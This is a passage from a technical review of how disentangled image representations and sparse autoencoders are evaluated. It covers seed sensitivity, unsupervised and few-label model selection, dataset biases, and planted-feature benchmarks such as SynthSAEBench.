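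But two runs that were both rotated by the same 45 degrees would also score 1. UDR is therefore useful only if runs do not share such a rotation, and Duan and colleagues justify this assumption with an analysis by Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius. Because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent, training favours decoders in which small changes to different latents change the image in perpendicular directions. The latents then separate by how strongly they affect the pixels, much as principal component analysis separates directions by variance. A given set of images therefore has a preferred orientation, to which successful runs return. This is the kind of inductive bias that the theorem requires, though the VAE's designers did not make the noise independent for this purpose.

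Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, some from the 2019 study's runs on dSprites and Shapes3D and others trained on car images. They compared its rankings with those of four metrics that use labels. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when UDR also compared models across different settings. The four metrics correlated with one another at 0.67 on average. If the scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.60 means that UDR and a labelled metric rank two models in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with about 74% for two labelled metrics correlated at 0.67.

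By that standard, UDR is nearly as good as a metric with labels, which qualifies the claim that nobody can recognise good runs without supervision. However, its correlation with MIG ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 across methods, datasets and ways of choosing the pairs. UDR does not need many comparisons. For β-VAE on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE metric was 0.51 with five partners per model and 0.61 with 45.

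Duan and colleagues also describe cases in which UDR seems to do better than the labelled metrics. A β-TCVAE model and a β-VAE model had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751), but the β-VAE model had a higher UDR score (0.607 against 0.444) and looked clearly more disentangled when the researchers moved one latent at a time. They add that labelled metrics depend on a single list of factors being correct, and that list can be arbitrary. For example, a code that describes colour by hue and saturation scores lower if the labels use red, green and blue.

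UDR has two acknowledged weaknesses. It cannot detect a single good model among bad ones, because a good model scores well only if another model resembles it. It also does not penalise a code for leaving factors out, and such codes often score higher than complete ones. A model that represents only position, and does so the same way in every run, would score very highly.

UDR receives only images, so the theorem still applies to it. However many runs it compares, they can produce similar codes that are entangled with respect to the true factors. Duan and colleagues could check for this only because dSprites and Shapes3D have labels.

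### Selection with a hundred labels

The other reply allows a few labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, asked how many labelled images it takes to tell good runs from bad ones. The models are still trained without labels, but someone then labels 100 or 1,000 images, computes a metric on them for each model, and keeps the model with the highest score.

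The researchers tried this with β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. For each method they trained groups of 36 models, one for each combination of six strengths and six seeds. They repeated the selection with five different sets of labelled images and four kinds of labels: exact, coarse (at most five values per factor), noisy (each value had a 10% chance of being random) and partial (only two factors labelled). This part of the study required 23,040 of the more than 52,000 models trained. For the final check, they computed all six metrics on 10,000 new examples.

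With 100 labelled images (0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D), MIG and DCI Disentanglement ranked the models much as most metrics did with all the labels. Modularity was again an exception. SAP did worse because it has to train a classifier for every factor, and 100 examples cannot cover the 183 car types in Cars3D. It improved considerably with 1,000 labels or with coarse labels.

Coarse labels did not visibly weaken the correlation, and noisy labels weakened it only slightly. Labelling only two factors weakened it more, but it stayed high. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely. They also found that it works even better to use the labels during training, by adding a term to the objective that rewards a match between the latents and the labelled values.

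This makes the seed problem manageable on these datasets. Some of the 36 models were good, and an afternoon of labelling is enough to find them. It does not achieve the original aim, because whoever labels the images has to know what the factors are. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot be used when people cannot interpret the observations. They also note that people can pick good models by inspecting them, and argue that this is supervision too and that researchers should make it explicit.

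### Whether newer papers report the seed

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use these methods as baselines, and their results confirm that the seed matters. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores for β-VAE on dSprites that range from 0.157 to 0.471 depending on the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.129. Scores for FactorVAE on Shapes3D varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Seed sensitivity depends on the method and the dataset, as we would expect from the 2019 tables.

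Ten seeds have become a common choice. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses ten on Cars3D and Shapes3D, with the same strengths for β-VAE and β-TCVAE as the 2019 study. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) also uses ten for each method, but tunes the strengths for each dataset. Averaging ten runs estimates a method's average score fairly well, since it cuts the random error to about a third of a single run's. Ten runs are less useful for estimating how bad an unlucky run can be.

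*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) gives the mean and spread over ten seeds for a new method and seven older ones. On Shapes3D, the new method has a DCI score of 0.837 ± 0.105, and the best older method has 0.723 ± 0.013. If the ± values are standard deviations, the new method is clearly better on average, but its scores vary much more between seeds, and a single run of it would score lower than a single run of the older method about one time in seven.

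Some newer methods vary less between seeds. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses a normalising flow, a network that maps images to codes through exactly reversible steps. On dSprites, with the better of two settings, its MIG matched that of the best VAE and varied a tenth as much between seeds, though its DCI score was lower. With the other setting, MIG was 0.14 ± 0.10, so the method's stability depends on the setting.

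Some papers cite the 2019 study without following its lesson. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses a single strength for each method and acknowledges that its poor result for β-VAE may be specific to β = 4. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trains every model with ten seeds, but for each family of models it reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper calls this a best-case protocol and lists it as a limitation. Selecting by reconstruction error is also a problem for readers interested in disentanglement, because it was one of the quantities that failed to identify well-disentangled runs in the 2019 study.

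## What happened when the images or the task changed

VAEs find the factors better than chance. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) reports average scores on dSprites, using a version of MIG, of 0.33 for β-VAE, 0.21 for the ordinary VAE, and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder, which has no noise and no KL term. According to the impossibility theorem, a method can only beat chance if it has a bias that suits the images. Rolínek and colleagues found such a bias in the noise that the encoder adds to each latent.

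### Why the latents line up with the factors

The general VAE objective does not favour any orientation of the code, because the decoder can undo any rotation and the prior is the same in every direction. But in practice the encoder computes a separate spread for each latent, so its noise cannot be correlated between latents. The designers of the VAE probably chose this for computational convenience, hence "by accident" in the paper's title.

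To see why independent noise matters, suppose that a small change in latent $j$ changes the image by the vector $\mathbf{c}_j$ per unit. Noise with spread $\sigma_j$ then adds an expected squared error of

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|\mathbf{c}_j\|^2$$

to the reconstruction. The encoder can reduce this error by shrinking the spreads, but the KL term charges about $-\ln \sigma_j$ for each latent. A fixed KL cost therefore fixes the product of the spreads, and the network can only decide how to divide the precision among the latents.

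Rolínek and colleagues give an example that amounts to an image of three pixels. One unit of the first latent changes the pixels by 4, −3 and 5, and one unit of the second changes them by 1, 1 and −1. The squared lengths of these vectors are 50 and 3, so the error is $50\sigma_1^2 + 3\sigma_2^2$. If $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ must equal $p$, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3}\,p \approx 24.5p$, which the network reaches by making the first latent much more precise than the second. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error is 52.4p. The rotated code contains the same information and has the same KL loss, but its noise causes more than twice as much error.

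In general, the error is smallest when different latents change the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data varies most. Because the drawing process is not linear, a VAE does something similar only locally, around each image. The proof assumes that every latent is either fairly precise or pure noise, which was a good approximation for at least 90% of the training time in every test.

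The argument holds only if the latents differ in how strongly they change the image. If two perpendicular latents change it equally, every rotation of them gives the same error. Horizontal and vertical movement of a round blob are such a pair, so we can't use the argument to predict which axes a network will use for the blob's position.

Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by giving β-VAE an encoder that can produce correlated noise, which removes the preferred orientation. The score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the plain autoencoder's 0.09. They also compared runs of the same β-VAE, some trained longer than others. Runs whose latents changed the image in more nearly perpendicular directions scored higher.

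A VAE should therefore recover the factors in datasets where they change the images in roughly perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

### Altered images with the same factors

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this dependence by adding a faint pattern to every image in dSprites and Shapes3D without changing the factor values. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D.

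Zietlow and colleagues first trained β-VAE several times on the original images and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. They then trained another network to compute a pattern from an image's true factor values, rewarding patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. They added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained models from scratch. For comparison, they trained models on images with random pixel noise of the same maximum size.

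The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds:

| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
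| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

SlowVAE is the video method of Klindt and colleagues. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) also uses the order of images in time, but it learns by distinguishing real sequences from shuffled ones and is not a VAE.

On Shapes3D, all four VAEs lost more than half their score on the altered images, and β-VAE fell almost to the level of a plain autoencoder (0.06). Random noise did not lower their scores. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone lowered β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14 and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that noise can hide factors such as orientation, which change few pixels in dSprites.

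The size of the drop also depends on the metric. The DCI Disentanglement score of β-VAE on Shapes3D fell from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise alone lowered it to 0.56. Retuning the methods did not help much. A much higher regularisation strength recovered some of the MIG, but only once the networks had started leaving factors out of the code.

The drop for SlowVAE is especially informative because the method has a proof of identifiability. The altered images have the same factors, which change over time in the same way, so the proof should apply to them about as well as to the originals. SlowVAE's high score on the original images therefore seems to come more from their convenient structure than from the proof's assumption about time. PCL's steady scores show that the altered images still contain enough information to find the factors.

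This experiment shows that VAEs scored well on Shapes3D largely because the dataset's factors happen to match the directions VAEs are biased towards. It does not show that VAEs would fail on natural images, since Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design a pattern specifically to make VAEs fail. They leave open whether natural images have the same convenient structure.

They also found that four entangled β-VAE models of Shapes3D all mixed wall colour and orientation in much the same way. In a plane formed by two latents, colour determined the angle and orientation determined the distance from the centre. This is a problem for Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which assumes that entangled codes differ from run to run.

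### Factors that tend to occur together

In dSprites and Shapes3D, every factor varies independently of the others. Träuble, Creager and colleagues point out in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020) that real factors are often correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet, although we can imagine a tall person with short feet.

They created such correlations by choosing training images unevenly. With two factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew images with probability

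$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and left the other factors independent. A smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. For continuous factors, the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of about 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, using the six methods of the 2019 study. They then measured how hard it was to separate the two correlated factors in the code; higher scores mean more entanglement. MPI3D in the table is a set of photographs of a robot arm.

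| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. On Shapes3D with a strong correlation, the models typically used one latent for size and angle rising together and another for departures from that trend. We would expect this from the PCA explanation, because two standard normal factors with a correlation of 0.8 have a variance of 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it, which makes the diagonal the main direction of variation.

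Träuble and colleagues also prove that a model with independent latents can match the distribution of such images exactly only if its code is entangled. If each factor had its own latent, the model would generate every combination of size and angle, including those that hardly ever occur in the data. This is worse than the impossibility theorem, in which the factors are independent and some wrong codes fit the data as well as the right one, because with correlated factors a wrong code fits better.

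The usual metrics did not reveal the problem because they combine results across all factors, and only two were entangled. But I would call this a limit of scope rather than a benchmark artefact, because the methods assume independent factors, and Kim and Mnih had acknowledged that most real data does not have them. The scores on dSprites and Shapes3D are still valid for independent factors.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that a model cannot store correlated factors in independent parts of its code, even when every image is fully labeled. The paper proposes training for conditional independence instead. Among objects of the same size, for example, the part of the code for size should carry no information about the viewing angle.

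Träuble and colleagues found two ways to repair the codes. In one, they used 100 labelled images after training to fit a linear regression that predicts the two factors from the two entangled latents. Replacing the latents with these predictions lowered the entanglement score on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the middle one. Using 10,000 labels hardly improved on this. The linear repair can fail if the correlation affects more than two latents, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order.

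The other repair needs no factor labels, but it requires pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Models trained on such pairs often reached a perfect DCI score, even when the factors were strongly correlated. The pairs followed the same correlation, so when the size changed, it stayed within the range that was common for that viewing angle. The models could still separate the factors because each pair showed one changing while the other stayed fixed.

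### From rendered images to photographs

Computer renderings also lack the imperfections of real cameras and surfaces. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues therefore built a closed box in which a robot arm holds a printed object in front of three cameras. Their dataset, MPI3D, contains 1,036,800 photographs, one for every combination of 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. They also rendered the same scenes in two styles, one almost indistinguishable from the photographs and one simplified.

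One experiment tested 270 models, trained with the six methods of the 2019 study, on a dataset with two rendered versions and one made of photographs. All the methods scored much better when the training and test images came from the same version. Encoders trained on either rendered version did poorly on the photographs.

*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports β-TCVAE's scores on the FactorVAE metric, where guessing among seven factors would score about 0.14. The method scored 0.58 on both the realistic renderings and the photographs when it was trained and tested on the same kind of image. An encoder trained on the renderings scored only 0.36 on the photographs, and one trained on the photographs scored 0.34 on the renderings. Real images were therefore no harder for this method than rendered ones when it could train on them. The scores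 dropped because the images changed between training and testing, which limits how far results on one kind of image apply to another.

The choice of settings transferred better than the encoders did. Gondal and colleagues picked the method and regularisation strength that scored best in simulation and compared them with a random choice on the photographs. The setting from the realistic renderings beat the random choice 72% of the time, and the one from the simplified renderings did so 78% of the time. With only three seeds per setting, the difference between the two may be chance. In the 2019 study, the advantage over a random choice nearly vanished when the dataset changed, with success rates of 55% to 59%. Settings probably transferred better between versions of MPI3D because they all show the same scene with the same factors. Using a simulation this way requires knowing the factors well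 enough to build it.

MPI3D still has independent factors and includes every combination of their values, so it tests whether methods work on images from real cameras but not whether they work on naturally occurring data.

### A real system that is simpler than the benchmarks

Causal representation learning, a newer line of research, tries to recover factors that may influence one another. Its methods use more information than single images, such as data from experiments that change one factor at a time, and many come with proofs of identifiability. Gamella, Bing and Runge tested three of these methods on a light tunnel in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025). In the tunnel, a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera, and sensors measure the light and the angles of the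 filters. The five factors to recover are the brightness of each colour and the angle of each filter.

The filters dim the light according to the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the image reveal the position of each filter. A network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the images, so the images contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that generates noise-free images and measurements from the same settings, to separate the effects of real noise from other problems.

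Contrastive CRL, the first method Gamella and colleagues tested, compares ordinary data with data in which the experimenters have shifted one factor. It reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.89 on the simulated images but only 0.29 on the real ones. (In this field, the coefficient compares latents with factor values, whereas the version for sparse autoencoders compares directions.) The method assumes that the factors fully determine the image, but real images contain noise from the lamp and the camera. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to this noise. Testing it only on noise-free data would have given a misleadingly good result, a benchmark artefact.

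The other two methods did about as badly on the simulated data as on the real data. Multiview CRL looks for factors shared by different instruments. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera and the light sensors, but it could not recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure them almost directly. CITRIS uses sequences labelled with the factor that the experimenters changed. On average, its latents explained only 9% of the variance of the matching factors on real data and 12% on simulated data.

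These two failures are weak evidence about the gap between simulated and real images, since the methods already failed in simulation. Gamella and colleagues searched over many settings, checked that their code worked on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers, and got help from the inventors of two of the methods. They still cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have worked. They also left out a step that the original CITRIS experiments used to choose among trained models, because that step requires the true factors. The results show that a method with a proof of identifiability and good scores on earlier synthetic data can still fail on a new and simpler system.

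Gamella and colleagues caution that only failure is informative in their test, because a method that succeeds on the light tunnel could still fail elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to testing sparse autoencoders on planted features.

### Whether a high score was useful

Researchers wanted disentangled codes partly because they expected other programs to learn from them with fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the 2019 study by training classifiers to predict the factors from the codes and comparing the accuracy from 100 labels with the accuracy from 10,000. Classifiers did not reliably learn more efficiently from codes with higher disentanglement scores. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues wrote, a little more cautiously, that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

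This kind of comparison can miss a benefit. Suppose one code gives 60% accuracy with 100 labels and 90% with 10,000, while another gives 40% and 60%. Both reach two-thirds of their final accuracy with 100 labels, but the first code is more useful. The 2019 study did find that codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to allow more accurate predictions. But some of the metrics reward codes from which a classifier can easily read the factors, so it isn't clear that disentanglement was the cause.

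van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used a harder task, and the team included two researchers from the 2019 study, Locatello and Bachem. Each puzzle is a grid of three by three images with the last one missing, as in some intelligence tests. In each row, between one and three factors stay constant. For example, all three objects in a row might have the same colour. The program has to work out which factors these are and choose the missing image from six candidates. The wrong candidates resemble the right one but break the rule.

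"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" reports an experiment that trained 360 encoders on images based on dSprites and Shapes3D, then trained 3,600 networks to solve visual reasoning puzzles using the encoders' codes. Networks with more disentangled codes learned from fewer puzzles. Most encoders reconstructed the images well, so the difference probably came from how the codes arranged the information rather than how much they contained.

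*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of images and also found a benefit, but only when the reasoning network had seen few puzzles. The task suits disentangled codes particularly well because its rules concern the same factors that the metrics use. For example, a code with one latent for colour makes it easy to check whether three objects have the same colour. The benefit might be smaller for a task whose rules do not match the labelled factors, so the positive result is compatible with the negative one from 2019.

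Researchers also hoped that disentangled models would handle new combinations of familiar factors. If a network has separate latents for shape and position, it should be able to draw a square on the right after training on squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing combinations from dSprites and Shapes3D before training and then checking whether the models could reconstruct them.

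The easiest test removed one small group of images from the training data, such as small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. All the models passed it, whether or not their codes were disentangled. A harder test removed every image with a square in the right half, and all the models failed. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct position, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in the training images.

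Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, which are a perfectly disentangled code, and it failed on the missing squares too. A better disentanglement method could not have fixed this, because the problem was in the decoder. The result shows a limit on what a disentangled code can achieve by itself, but it does not mean the disentanglement scores were wrong.

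The models of Träuble and colleagues did better in a similar situation. One was trained on Shapes3D images in which size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. It could reconstruct combinations of the two that were absent from its training data, even though its code mixed them. Size and angle change gradually, so the new images may have been close enough to the training images, whereas dSprites has no gradual path from an ellipse to a square. That explanation is uncertain, since Träuble and colleagues report similar behaviour for object colour, which they treat as a set of categories.

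*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the link between disentanglement and handling new combinations of factors as unresolved, and notes that Montero and colleagues studied only some kinds of network. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites later work by Montero's group in which highly disentangled models still failed on new combinations when the factors interacted.

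## Scoring sparse autoencoders on planted features

Sparse autoencoders had an equivalent of dSprites by 2022, when Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture tested them on planted features. They drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions, and made some features more frequent than others and some likely to occur together. After training, they compared each planted direction with the most similar learned one. The autoencoders recovered the planted directions, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might just as well reconstruct the data from unrelated directions.

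Recovery was good with sparsity penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as planted features recovered nearly all of the planted features. Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so a user has to tune both settings together.

Nobody can measure recovery on a real language model, so Conjecture also looked for signs of good settings that need no ground truth. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the assumption that correct dictionaries will resemble each other and incorrect ones will differ. Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking relies on the same assumption about image codes. When the team tried the method on a small language model, the results differed so much from the synthetic ones that they planned to adjust the synthetic data to make the results more similar.

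### A study modelled on the image benchmarks

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, explicitly modelled their study on the image work. They trained small language models on three artificial languages (matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences), then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. Because they had written the grammars, they knew the quantities behind each text, such as how many brackets were still open or which words were adjectives. How the language models represent these quantities depends on their training, because the researchers did not plant them as directions.

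The autoencoders found latents for some of these quantities. One latent was active only on adjectives, and another was active exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part to be complete. However, their quality depended heavily on the training settings. The table shows how often the language model still produced valid text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced its activations. The results are for autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest latents, and are averaged over values of $k$ and dictionary sizes.

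| What the training normalised | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 49.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| input | 50.0% | 99.8% | 80.8% |
| input and decoder directions | 3.5% | 69.1% | 50.1% |
| input and reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes did much worse. They reached 33% in one of the twelve cases and less than 7% in the others.

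The table shows a fairly clear trend. Normalising the reconstruction was the worst choice in all three languages, and normalising the decoder directions was the next worst. Keeping the $k$ largest latents beat the penalty in eleven of twelve comparisons. Menon and colleagues see no clear trend and compare these numbers to the 2019 image study. But users can learn to avoid the bad settings here, whereas they could learn no such rule from the seed variation in that study.

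Menon and colleagues' other main finding is that latents that track a known quantity often have no effect on the model's output. They fixed the adjective latent at a range of values while the model generated text, and the share of adjectives hardly changed. Fixing the arithmetic latent did not change how many parts the model added either. A high correlation with a known quantity therefore does not show that the model uses the latent. They got latents with causal effects more often by adding a training term that compares pairs of tokens, an idea they took from the image methods that learn from pairs.

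### Three scores for one dictionary

The score used in 2022 is nearest-match recovery. If the planted directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the learned directions $\mathbf{w}_j$ all have length 1, it is

$$\mathrm{recovery}(\mathbf{d}_i) = \max_j \mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i$$

Researchers find each planted feature's highest cosine similarity to any learned feature, then either average these values over all planted features, which gives the mean max cosine similarity, or count the planted features whose value exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.

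The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each learned direction to match only one planted feature:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of planted features, and $M$ is the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

Neither of these scores depends on when a latent is active. To measure this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the planted feature whose direction is most similar. Precision $p$ is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present, and recall $r$ is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them as $2pr/(p+r)$, and the benchmark averages it over all latents.

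Suppose we plant three perpendicular features, each active on 10% of inputs independently of the others, and train an autoencoder with three latents. One latent points halfway between features 1 and 2 and is active whenever either of them is. The other two latents both point along feature 3 and are active exactly when it is.

| Planted feature | Nearest match | One-to-one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
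| 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Nearest-match recovery counts the blended latent twice. One-to-one matching can use it only once, so it pairs feature 2 with the spare copy of feature 3.

This autoencoder's average F1 score is even higher, at 0.90. The blended latent has 100% recall and 53% precision, so its F1 is 0.69, and the two copies each get 1. Neither the duplicate nor the poorly represented feature lowers the average. An autoencoder with thousands of copies of one perfect latent would get an F1 of 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also divide the number of distinct best matches by the number of latents, which gives two-thirds here.

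MCC can also be high when features are missing. If there are fewer latents than planted features, MCC averages only over the latents, so features without a latent do not lower the score.

### A test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active independently of the others, and an average of 20 were active per input. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the number of features and the average number active.

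The test compared four types of autoencoder. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, from the first group of latents up to the full dictionary, and each has to reconstruct the input by itself.

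A planted feature counted as recovered if its nearest match had a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. Yet the last three types explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good reconstruction.

TopK's success shows that the data contains enough information to find the planted directions, so the other types must have failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting how many latents can be active on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The result is somewhat surprising because the number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka can adapt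 to that while TopK cannot.

In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 316,000 inputs to 1 in 16. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count rare and frequent features equally. Given the range of frequencies, the most frequent 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. So the three weaker types may have found the directions that account for about half of all activations, though this would not help someone looking for a rare concept. But the rarest features occur only about three times in a million inputs, and Korznikov and colleagues do not report how many synthetic inputs they used for training. Some features may be missing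 because they hardly ever appeared in the training data.

### SynthSAEBench

Unlike the smaller test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench has many planted features that depend on one another. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which every parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. The features also have weaker random correlations with one another.

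The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so even a perfect one would leave out three-quarters of the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect a real language model to have more features than any practical autoencoder has latents.

The comparison covered five types of autoencoder, each trained with five seeds at each of several L0 values between 15 and 45. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstructions but low MCC and F1. In place of an ordinary encoder, they repeatedly pick the learned direction that best fits what remains of the activation and subtract its contribution.

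To find out why good reconstruction went with poor recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since planted directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other types of autoencoder explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. Planted features are well suited to this experiment because nobody can change the overlap in a real language model and leave everything else the same.

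### How high the scores can go

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labels, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, which shows that most of the information is easy to read from the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap between the probes and the sparse autoencoders to a limitation of current sparse autoencoders.

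Besides having labels, the probes have a slight advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise F1 on held-out data, but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. A better threshold for the latents might remove some weak false activations and narrow the gap.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a follow-up post, describes how Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, nearly closed the gap without labels by testing changes to the autoencoder with only light guidance. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The changes included starting with a higher $k$ and gradually lowering it, and using a more elaborate encoder.

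The post's author suspects that many of these gains come from over-optimising for one synthetic model, and plans to test on models with other correlations and frequencies. The worry is reasonable because, in the 2019 image study, settings chosen on one dataset lost most of their advantage on another.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports in its discussion that a decoder with 4,096 directions reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when trained on the true feature activations, which is equivalent to having a perfect encoder. An MCC of 0.84 is close to that result, although it looks low next to an F1 of 0.97.

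This limit comes from training a small dictionary to minimise reconstruction error, not from the definition of MCC. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) built an artificial autoencoder from the first 4,096 planted directions and their true activations, and this autoencoder scores exactly 1 on both MCC and F1. To see how training lowers the score, suppose a parent feature has a latent but its four children do not, and each child is active a quarter of the times the parent is, at the same strength as the parent. The best decoder direction for the parent then includes a quarter of each child's direction. If the five feature directions are perpendicular, the decoder direction's cosine similarity with the parent is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$.

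This kind of training is therefore unlikely to achieve an MCC much above 0.84 with 4,096 latents. Matching the planted directions more closely would require a larger dictionary or a different objective.

### Why the seeds hardly matter

On SynthSAEBench, the spread between seeds was too small to see in the plots for most types of autoencoder, whereas in the image study seeds accounted for an average of 41% of the variance in scores. The small spread makes it much easier to tell whether one type of sparse autoencoder really scores better than another. Training one also takes only 15 to 20 minutes on a fast graphics processor, so researchers can easily repeat their experiments.

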